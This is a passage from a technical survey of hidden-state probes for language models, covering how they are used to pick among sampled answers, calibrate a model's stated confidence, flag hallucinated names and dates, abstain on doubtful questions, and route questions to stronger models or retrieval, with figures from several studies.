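*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes another reason why probes and voting might agree. It argues that a direction trained to separate right answers from wrong ones largely follows the probability the model assigns to each answer. Vote counts estimate the same probabilities, so such a probe would usually choose the answer that wins the vote.

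To test this, they trained one group of probes on questions where the model gave the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong one, and a second group on questions where the wrong answer was more probable. Both training sets labelled the answers correctly. On new questions, the first group chose more right answers than a simple baseline that used the average probability of each answer's tokens, while the second group chose fewer than the baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

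Yu and colleagues also trained probes using only pairs of wrong answers, teaching each probe to give a higher score to the answer to which the language model assigned a higher probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. The model's most probable option was usually correct, so a probe that had learned only to follow the model's probabilities appeared to detect correctness.

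Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and results may differ for open-ended ones. Gekhman and colleagues added reference answers by hand, and the probe sometimes ranked these first even though the model gave them almost no probability. This is evidence against the strongest version of the idea, although the wording of the training examples may explain some of these cases.

### Four answers to a logic puzzle

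Kirin tested selection on synthetic logic puzzles with the 2.6-billion-parameter model Ouro. The system sampled four answers to each puzzle and returned the one that a probe on the hidden states scored highest. For 39 test puzzles, the four samples included both right and wrong answers. A random choice among them would be right 23 times on average, and the probe's choice was right 34 times. A selector that used only visible features, such as an answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, was right 35 times.

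Succeeding at the task mostly meant avoiding unfinished answers. In 34 of the 39 sets, at least one answer had no final choice that the grading program could read, and on 26 puzzles avoiding such answers guaranteed a correct pick. Kirin therefore resampled until all four answers had a readable choice. On 32 test puzzles with answers resampled this way, choosing at random would be right about 21 times. Choosing by the visible features was right 24 times, and choosing by the probe was right 27 times. The probe may be better here, but a lead of three puzzles is too small to establish that.

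Kirin's other tests show that text can also reveal which of two answers to the same question is better. A probe that read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier that counted words in the same text did so in 75%. On a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, and 52% when it did not. The probe seems to have detected the model rushing to a conclusion, which a reader of the text could also notice.

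An early signal can still save computation if the system uses it to drop answers before they are finished. Kirin generated six answers to each of 180 harder puzzles, then simulated a system that kept the two with the highest probe scores after 80 tokens and returned the one with the higher score at the end. This system was 45.6% accurate, compared with 42.2% for finishing four answers and returning the one that the same probe scored highest. The difference was within the margin of error.

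### Baselines, training data and model type

Gekhman and colleagues and Xi and colleagues use different baselines for their headline comparisons, which makes their results look further apart than they are. Gekhman and colleagues' paper, *Inside-Out*, reports a 12% gain relative to a single greedy answer, while Xi and colleagues compare their probe with a vote. Against voting, Gekhman and colleagues' probe gained 1.7 points on average, and Xi and colleagues' probe lost about 0.5.

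Most of the second probe's gain over a single sample came from having 32 samples to choose from. On EntityQuestions, a single sample from Qwen3-14B was right 26.7% of the time, voting was right 30.6% of the time, and the probe's choice from 32 samples was right 31.5% of the time. Measured against a single sample, the probe's relative gain was 18%, which makes it look as successful as the first probe. This slightly overstates the probe's benefit, because a random sample is usually easier to beat than a greedy answer. Neither study compared its probe's choices with those of a classifier trained on the text, although such a classifier did about as well as the probe on Kirin's first set of puzzles.

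The training data could explain much of the remaining difference of about two points. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so it had to learn what distinguishes them. Xi and colleagues trained on one answer per question. Their probe could lower its error by learning which questions the model usually gets right, and the within-question results suggest it mainly did this. Gekhman and colleagues chose paired answers to avoid this problem, but they did not test training on single answers with their own data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

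Their probe also had an advantage because it was trained on the same four kinds of question it was tested on. This can't be the whole explanation, because Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and found a near-tie there too.

The two studies also used different kinds of model. Gekhman and colleagues' models answered immediately, and a random sample was right only 13.3% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the greedy answer, so a selector had many wrong answers to reject. Xi and colleagues' models reasoned first and sampled less randomly, which probably made the vote harder to beat. The probes also read different tokens, and only Gekhman and colleagues' probe read the answer itself. That difference may matter less, because Xi and colleagues tried seven positions, including the last token of the answer, and the position they chose always scored close to the best.

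Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from different baselines, and the paired training data most plausibly explains the rest. A researcher could check this by training one probe on pairs and another on single answers, using the same reasoning model, and comparing both with voting and P(True). Even if training on pairs adds the full two points, that is a small gain for generating dozens or hundreds of answers to every question. All of these results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

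### A model that states the probe's confidence

Because their probe was much better at judging questions than at choosing answers, Xi and colleagues used it to correct the confidence a model states in its text. They call the method probe-guided self-distillation. It needs hidden states only during training, so the finished model can report its confidence through an ordinary text interface.

Each reasoning model answered TriviaQA training questions 20 times and stated a confidence from 1 to 100 each time. The probe scored every answer, and a program replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the chain of thought mentioned a number. The program left the answers unchanged, even when they were wrong. For example, Qwen named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow, but the program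 kept "York" and changed 85 to 66.

Another language model then rejected examples whose wording no longer matched the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the same model from before its training as an assistant on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They also tried a variant that gave every answer to a question the average of that question's 20 probe scores.

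The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, before and after.

| Source of the stated confidence | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, other three datasets | Ministral, TriviaQA | Ministral, other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| Fine-tuned on each answer's probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.029 | 0.140 |
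| Fine-tuned on the question's average score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.089 |

The question averages worked better on the unfamiliar datasets, as one would expect if the probe's scores contain more information about the question than about the particular answer.

The share of the 20 samples that were right worked less well as a training label than the probe's score, although it seems a more obvious choice and estimates the model's accuracy more closely. Qwen models fine-tuned on these shares had an error of 0.093 on TriviaQA and 0.227 on the other datasets. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's scores because they depend only on its hidden states. The actual shares also contain variation that the hidden states do not encode, which the model can only memorise for each training question.

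The method improved the model's stated confidence but not its answers. Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 72.9% to 74.9%, but the same fine-tuning without the probe's scores gave 74.7%. The gain came from starting with the earlier version of the model.

Weighting votes by the new confidence raised accuracy slightly, but the gain over a plain vote was within the margin of error. With 16 answers to each TriviaQA question, a vote in which each answer counted in proportion to its confidence gave 79.1% accuracy, and a plain vote gave 78.6%. Returning the answer with the highest stated confidence gave 77.8%. A perfect selector would have reached 87.2%.

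None of these methods catches a mistake that the model makes every time. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong option in every order, the probe still gave its answers an average score of 0.67, and the fine-tuned model's stated confidence averaged 0.69. Voting can't correct these mistakes either, because the wrong answer always wins.

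## Stopping an answer when a probe flags an invented detail

When every answer a model samples is wrong, a selector cannot pick a correct one, but the system can still avoid a false statement by declining to answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the base model writes, so a system can stop an answer as soon as a probe flags an invented name or date. They designed the probes for answers of several paragraphs and tested them on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

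### Labelling names, dates and citations

A single right-or-wrong label is too coarse for a long answer, since a biography can give the correct birth year and the wrong university. Obeso and colleagues labelled short phrases copied word for word from the answer, mostly names, places, dates, quantities and citations. Earlier fact-checking systems split a text into claims and rewrite each one before searching for evidence, but the rewritten claims no longer line up with particular tokens, so they can't serve as labels for a probe that scores tokens.

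To get answers full of such details, they started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and wrote a set about ten times as large, LongFact++. Its prompts ask about narrow topics such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, about notable people, about research literature with references, and about landmark US court cases. (The AI company Goodfire later used LongFact++ prompts to train the probes in a system that corrects a model's answers.)

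Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, picked out the details in each answer, searched the web for each one, and labeled it supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues treated details with either of the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail counted as invented if the search found no evidence for it.

Some errors involve a whole phrase rather than a single name or number. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy is real and 1946 is an ordinary year, but the person may never have been elected. In such cases Claude often marked the whole phrase. Half the marked phrases had five tokens or fewer, and about a tenth had more than 13.

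Obeso and colleagues audited Claude's labels in two ways. First, a person independently checked 50 of the details and agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. Second, the researchers planted 904 errors in 100 reworded passages from Wikipedia. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It correctly labelled every planted error it picked out for checking, so the ones it missed were all errors it hadn't picked out. Errors in real model output are probably harder to check than errors in Wikipedia text, so the labels used for training and testing may be less accurate than these figures suggest.

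### Scoring a phrase by its highest token

The basic verifier is a linear probe that reads each token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. It estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated detail. A phrase's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

Training needs some care because a label covers a whole phrase when only part of it may be wrong. If a model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2004, only the final "02" is false. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The usual training loss for a token labelled as hallucinated is −ln(p), which is small when the score p is near 1. Added up over the four tokens, it comes to 6.3, and nearly all of that penalises the probe for low scores on three harmless tokens. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

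loss = (1 − ω) × (loss over all tokens) + ω × (loss on each phrase's highest score)

The second part uses only the 0.9 and gives a loss of 0.1. For a phrase labelled as supported, a highest score of 0.9 would give a loss of −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.3, so the probe has to give every token in a supported phrase a low score. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, every token contributes, which keeps learning stable, and later training focuses on the most informative token in each phrase. Each token inside a marked phrase counts ten times as much as a token outside one, because the rest of the text would otherwise dominate the first part of the loss.

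### Adapters and the penalty for changing the model

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger verifier that alters the base model with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to the model's weight matrices. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, if each thin matrix is 16 numbers wide, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapters learn to make the hidden states easier for the probe at the end to read.

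But the model also uses the same hidden states to produce its answer, so the adapters can make the answer worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained for detection alone raised the AUROC on long answers from 0.854 to 0.894 but lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. When GPT-4.1 compared answers from the adapted and original models, it chose the adapted model's only 36% of the time.

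Adding a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence repaired nearly all of this damage. This divergence measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. With equal weight on the penalty and the detection loss, MMLU accuracy returned to 71.2%, GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model 53% of the time, and the AUROC was still 0.890.

The adapted models sometimes became more cautious with a weak penalty of another kind. For example, Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a match and added that it could not confirm the name. Obeso and colleagues give only a few such examples and did not measure whether the adapted models made fewer errors overall.

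### Comparison with semantic entropy

Their main rival method was semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split six, three and one, it is 0.90, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests the model is guessing. For a detail in a long answer, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before the detail, sampled ten continuations and had GPT-4.1 group them. This probably puts the method at a disadvantage, because a sentence about someone's career can continue in several ways that are all true.

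The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The percentage is the share of hallucinations the method detects when its threshold wrongly flags 10% of the correct items (recall at a 10% false positive rate). HealthBench is a set of medical questions. The probes were not trained on it or on the mathematics problems.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
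| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The probes have a large lead on long answers, where no measure based on output probabilities exceeded 0.76 for either Llama model. Their lead on trivia is less consistent. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.94, above the linear probe's 0.92. Obeso and colleagues also made the trivia test easier by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

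The probes were trained on labelled data and semantic entropy was not, but Obeso and colleagues also compared the probes with a method that used labels. They asked each Llama model, after it had finished an answer, whether a given sentence in it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models on labelled examples to answer this question improved the results only marginally. Other prompts or training methods might help more, but this comparison is better evidence for reading hidden states than beating untrained baselines is.

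### Reading another model's text

Like Gnosis, these probes can score answers from other models. Obeso and colleagues ran each model's answers through the other four and scored them with those models' probes. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of a model's own probe. Larger models made better detectors, and text from smaller models was easier to judge.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, applied this to much larger models. After the answer is finished, their system uses GPT-4o mini to split it into single claims. It then runs each claim separately through a language model and applies a simple classifier to the hidden state. The last token's hidden state worked best. They trained the classifier on LongFact answers and tested it on biographies, using labels from automated searches.

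The AUROC was 0.73 for Llama models with 3 billion parameters, 0.74 with 8 billion, 0.75 with 70 billion and 0.76 with 405 billion, so making the model 135 times larger added only 0.03. A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.77 on the largest model's claims, compared with 0.76 for a probe on the largest model's own hidden states. Scores were lower on claims by GPT-4o mini, a closed model, ranging from 0.62 when the probe used the smallest model's hidden states to 0.71 when it used the largest's.

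These figures are well below those of Obeso and colleagues, but the two tests differ in their questions, labels and amount of training data. Han and colleagues trained on as few as 25 topics and tested on 30 people. Their main result is that the probes used up to 100 times less computation while doing better than semantic entropy and P(True) and about as well as the best sampling methods.

### Abstaining on SimpleQA

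Obeso and colleagues used SimpleQA's short factual questions to test whether detecting invented details makes a system more reliable. They monitored each answer with the KL-penalised probe and replaced it with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The table shows the results with and without the probe. The last two columns come from multiplying the attempt rate by the conditional accuracy.

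| Base model | Questions attempted | Conditional accuracy | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 |
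| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

At this threshold, conditional accuracy roughly doubled or more for every model. The method removed between 80% and 87% of the wrong answers, but it also removed 46% of the correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 55% for Llama-3.3-70B and 71% for Qwen. Obeso and colleagues say that reducing hallucinations meaningfully means losing about half of the correct answers, and they call the method impractical for users who want both accuracy and helpfulness.

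The probe was much less accurate on SimpleQA than its TriviaQA score suggests. For Llama-3.3-70B, it flagged 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. If the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.98 for the adapter probe on TriviaQA. SimpleQA is harder, and it includes questions a model gets right only some of the time, which the TriviaQA test left out.

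The scores were also badly calibrated on these questions. An answer passed only if every token scored 0.5 or less, so most passing answers would have been right if the scores were calibrated. But 89% of Qwen's passing answers were wrong.

### When declining pays

Whether this trade is worth making depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, here called λ, in the scoring rule that Wei and colleagues suggested, where a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance that an answer is right is q, the expected score for giving it is

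q × 1 − (1 − q) × λ

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means when q × (1 + λ) > λ, or

q > λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, λ is 1 and the system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 times the reward raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 times the reward raises it to 90%. If there is no penalty for errors, the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer.

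For Llama-3.3-70B, the score per 1,000 questions is 212 − 549λ without the probe and 96 − 95λ with it, where λ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The probe removes 454 wrong answers but also 116 right ones, so it raises the score only when λ exceeds 116/454, or about 0.26. Once λ passes about 1, both scores are negative, and a system that declined every question would do better. The threshold of 0.5 is therefore useful only when λ is between about 0.26 and 1. For Qwen, the useful range is 0.05 to 0.13. An application where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good would need a stricter threshold, which would remove still more right answers.

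Most tests of language models set λ to zero and so reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented detail. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to reject even a good verifier if it withholds answers. The paper proposes that benchmarks state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses.

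Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this argument on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree, and the system declines to answer if they don't. This check doesn't use hidden states. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from the accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

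| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The agreement check lowered overall accuracy for all four models, so they would score worse on a leaderboard based on accuracy. With a penalty of 1 for each error, all four scores rose, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.28. The check removed 8% to 27% of these models' right answers, a smaller share than the probe removed from the open models, but it also removed fewer of the wrong ones. The models differ too much for this to show which method is better, and the agreement check requires the base model to generate at least twice as much text.

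Withholding answers was least useful for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model. About a third of the answers the check withheld were right, so withholding them helps only if λ is above roughly 0.5. For GPT-5, the threshold is about 0.23.

Stating the penalty for an error in the question also helped. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check, and adding the check raised it to 0.30. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, although declining every question would have scored zero. They still answered too often, presumably because they were overconfident. A well-calibrated verifier could help with that, but Kalai and colleagues did not test one.

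### Long answers with many details

Obeso and colleagues tested stopping only on questions with a single short answer. The same rule would work badly on the long answers they built the probes for. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 10% of true details and an answer contains 40 details, all true. If the false alarms are independent, a system that stopped at the first flag would cut off the answer about 98.5% of the time.

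Marking or deleting single claims is more practical. Han and colleagues removed claims in order of their probe's score, lowest first, and measured the accuracy of those that remained. Accuracy rose steadily for models with 8 billion parameters or more. For the 3-billion-parameter model, removing claims by score was no better than removing them at random until more than 70% had been removed.

About 71% of the 70-billion-parameter model's claims were true. If a probe's scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with the reported AUROC of 0.75 and a 10% false-alarm rate would delete about 10 of the 29 false claims in every 100, along with 7 true ones. This would raise the share of true claims from 71% to 78%. A probe that caught 72% of the false claims, as the adapter probe did on LongFact, would raise the share to 89% while deleting the same number of true ones.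 Either way, the reader gets fewer true claims, and the gaps may make the text harder to follow.

### Probes on deployed models

No AI laboratory seems to have publicly reported using hallucination probes on a deployed model in 2026. Obeso and colleagues judged their probes too unreliable for deployed use, since even the best missed about 30% of the hallucinations in LongFact answers while flagging 10% of the true details.

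*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the closest published case, in which probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes need far less computation than a second language model used as a monitor. Their main weakness was unfamiliar input. For example, probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

Hallucination probes have a similar weakness. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. Training on long answers and testing on trivia lowered the score by less than 0.05. Developers therefore can't rely on cheap trivia labels to check the long answers that people often ask for. Checking long answers by web search cost Han and colleagues about $6.60 per 1,000 claims.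 At that rate, checking a million claims would cost $6,600, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

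## Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model or a search

Withholding doubtful answers removed more than half of Llama-3.3-70B's correct answers on SimpleQA. A system can instead pass the doubtful questions to a stronger model, or search for documents that contain the answer. Unlike withholding, this can raise overall accuracy, because the stronger model or the documents may supply facts that the base model lacks.

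### A probe that runs while the model answers

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a probe for this purpose. It reads the hidden states of every token in the question at one middle layer, such as layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. A small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters weighs the tokens and combines them into a single probability that the model will answer correctly. To train the probe, they collected one answer per question from the base model and had GPT-4o mark each answer right or wrong.

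The model computes these hidden states before it writes the answer, so the probe can run while the model starts writing. The probe takes less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token. If the score falls below a threshold, the system drops the answer and sends the question to a stronger model or a search, having lost less time than it takes to generate one token. Otherwise, the user gets the answer with no added delay.

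On four sets of questions, the question-only probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. A version that also read the answer scored 0.87 to 0.94. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can't detect errors of logic or errors a model has learned from false training data, so a router that relied on it would not send those questions to a stronger model or a search.

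They describe the router but report neither its accuracy nor its cost. The closest result is a curve for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where accuracy rises from 85.7% on all questions to 91.6% on the 80% with the highest scores and 97.7% on the top 40%. But their dataset statistics list the model's TriviaQA accuracy as 56.7%. From 56.7%, dropping a fifth of the questions could raise accuracy to 71% at most, so the curve must use different questions or a different measure of accuracy.

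### The verifier's share of the gain

A rough calculation shows what such a router might achieve. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B answers 567 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.87 and flags 10% of the right answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, the probe flags 57 right answers and 273 wrong ones. The system keeps the other 510 right answers and sends the 330 flagged questions to a stronger model. To match the original accuracy, the stronger model has to answer 57 of them correctly, or 17%.

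Suppose the stronger model would answer 75% of all the questions correctly but only 60% of the flagged ones, which are harder. It then gets 198 of the 330 flagged questions right, and the 510 correct answers the router kept bring the total to 708. Sending 330 questions chosen at random would give about 628. Of the 141 correct answers that routing adds, about 61 come from using a stronger model and 80 from choosing which questions to send.

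Sending every question to the stronger model would give 750 correct answers, so in this example the router saves money but is less accurate. The router could be more accurate only if the base model beat the stronger model on the questions left to it, but the base model gets 76% of those right and the stronger model would get 82%.

### Routing mathematics problems among five options

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, measured the accuracy and cost of a complete router on mathematics problems rather than factual questions. The router chose among five options, which were two 7-billion-parameter models and gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. Each option answered a problem five times and returned the most common answer.

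A linear probe for each option estimates its chance of success from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The router chooses the option with the highest value of

estimated chance of success − λ × cost

where cost is an average for each option, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the cheapest option has an 85% chance of success and a cost of 0, and the dearest has a 93% chance and a cost of 1. With λ at 0.10, their values are 0.85 and 0.83, so the router picks the cheap one. With λ at 0.02, the dear one wins by 0.91 to 0.85.

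The table gives results on the MATH benchmark, with costs in dollars for the whole test. The router's costs include having every model read every question.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b alone, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b alone, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B alone | 91.4% | $18.43 |
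| gpt-oss-20b alone, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice among the five | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Choice by agreement among each option's answers | 92.4% | $77.88 |
| Probe router, λ = 1.00 | 89.2% | $5.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.02 | 92.8% | $20.46 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect router | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues emphasise that the router matches the accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost. But most of that saving is possible without a probe, since switching every problem from high to medium effort saves 71% and lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points. At λ = 0.10, the router is 0.7 points more accurate than medium effort and costs 78 cents more.

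The results at λ = 0, where the router ignores cost, are better evidence for the probes. The router was 1.1 points more accurate than the best single option, at two thirds of the price of high effort. It could beat every option because they fail on different problems. Choosing by agreement, a measure of output confidence, was slightly less accurate and cost three times as much, because all five options had to answer every problem first.

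The router helped less on the other two benchmarks. On grade-school problems, sending every question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as nearly every router setting and cost less than the settings that matched it. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the router matched high effort's 93.3% accuracy at about a third less cost, but this test had only 30 problems.

They also tested a simple threshold rule like the one in *DRIFT*. The rule sent a problem to Qwen2.5-Math-7B if that model's estimated chance of success was at least 0.6, and otherwise to gpt-oss-20b at medium effort. This matched the larger model's accuracy at 17% lower cost.

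The linear probe was worse at predicting whether gpt-oss-20b would succeed when the model reasoned more. Its AUROC, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their probe to work better on larger models, because its scores held steady or improved as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. However, they tested only models that don't reason at length.

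### Newer models and simpler signals

*Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) uses probes that read only the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a small model that processes the question but never answers it. From these states, the probes predict how likely each of several larger models is to succeed and how many tokens each will write. Predicting length matters because a reasoning model's output can be many times longer on one problem than on another.

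On a set of programming problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone got 89.3% right. A router using both predictions cost 49% as much, but got only about 80% right, or 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy. Without the length predictions, a router with the same accuracy cost 69% as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The saving from predicting length depended heavily on having a cheap model that could solve many of the problems. When Milios and Pal removed that model, the saving fell from 27.8% to 6.5%.

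Because the probes read a separate model, this design also works when the answering model is closed. *LLM Router* (2026), for example, uses the hidden states of open models to predict whether closed ones will succeed. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that simple classifiers on hidden states could compete with more complex routers.

Once the small model has answered, its output confidence is competitive with hidden-state probes as a signal for when to use a stronger model. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of deciding when a model with 1 to 8 billion parameters should pass a question to Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o mini. Hidden-state probes and perplexity, which needs no training, consistently ranked in the top three, while the confidence that models stated in words did poorly. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for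 Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that in this benchmark the small models matched the large ones on the 20% of questions where the small models were most confident. The main advantage of a question-only probe over perplexity is therefore speed, because the probe can run before the small model answers.

### Training on error rates

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sampled ten answers per question and used the share of wrong ones as the training target. A label based on a single answer doesn't show how often the model gets the question wrong.

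Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) uses the same idea. Miftakhova and Zaytsev applied it to probes on frozen models with up to 9 billion parameters, and their probe also learns which of the question's tokens to weight.

| Question-only method, AUROC on SQuAD | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Linear probe on averaged hidden states | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
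| Weighted tokens, single-answer labels | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Weighted tokens, error-rate targets | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The linear probe copies the question-only classifier in FactCheckmate, a 2025 system, and is a weak baseline because it reads only the last layer. Weighting the tokens accounts for most of the improvement on SQuAD, a set of short-answer questions. The error-rate targets improved the score by up to 0.05 on SQuAD but did not improve it for two of the five models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not test whether the better scores lead to better routing.

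### Searching only when the probe is doubtful

Retrieved documents can supply missing facts without a stronger model, but irrelevant ones can mislead a model that already had the right answer. *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses probes to decide when to search. The base model first writes some reasoning and an answer. The probes, which are small neural networks at several layers, then read the average hidden state of that text. If their combined score favours a search, the system retrieves documents and the model answers again. The probes also check the new answer and can trigger another search.

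The table gives average accuracy on five sets of 500 questions.

| Method | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 29.2% | 24.4% |
| Always search once | 27.4% | 32.4% |
| Search according to token probabilities and attention (DRAGIN) | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Search according to a classifier of the question's text (Adaptive-RAG) | 26.8% | 30.2% |
| Search according to the probes | 35.8% | 34.7% |

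For Mistral-7B, the documents account for most of the benefit. Always searching added 8.0 points, and the probe-guided system added another 2.3.

Searching on every question lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that, among questions Gemma could answer correctly without documents, searching every time led to wrong answers on 15% to 30%, depending on the dataset. The probe-guided system got 3% to 9% of them wrong. It didn't search at all on 57% of questions.

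Combined with the accuracy figures, those damage rates imply that, per 100 questions, always searching corrected roughly four of Gemma's wrong answers and made about six right ones wrong, while the probe-guided system corrected about nine and made about two wrong. Skipping some searches can explain why the system did less damage, but not why it corrected more answers. The extra corrections probably came from the search procedure, which adds the model's draft answer to the query and can search several times. A fair test of the probes would compare them with random triggering of the same search procedure.

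The probes do seem to contribute to the system's accuracy. When Baek and colleagues varied the threshold and the number of probes, the system's accuracy and the probes' accuracy had a correlation of 0.93.

### Questions to a teacher

A weaker model can also ask for help partway through a problem. In *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), a "student" model pauses during a mathematics problem and writes several possible questions about its reasoning. A probe compares the hidden states before and after each question and estimates how often the student would then reach the right answer. If the lowest estimate is 0.6 or less, the system sends the question with the highest estimate to a "teacher", and the student rewrites its latest step using the reply.

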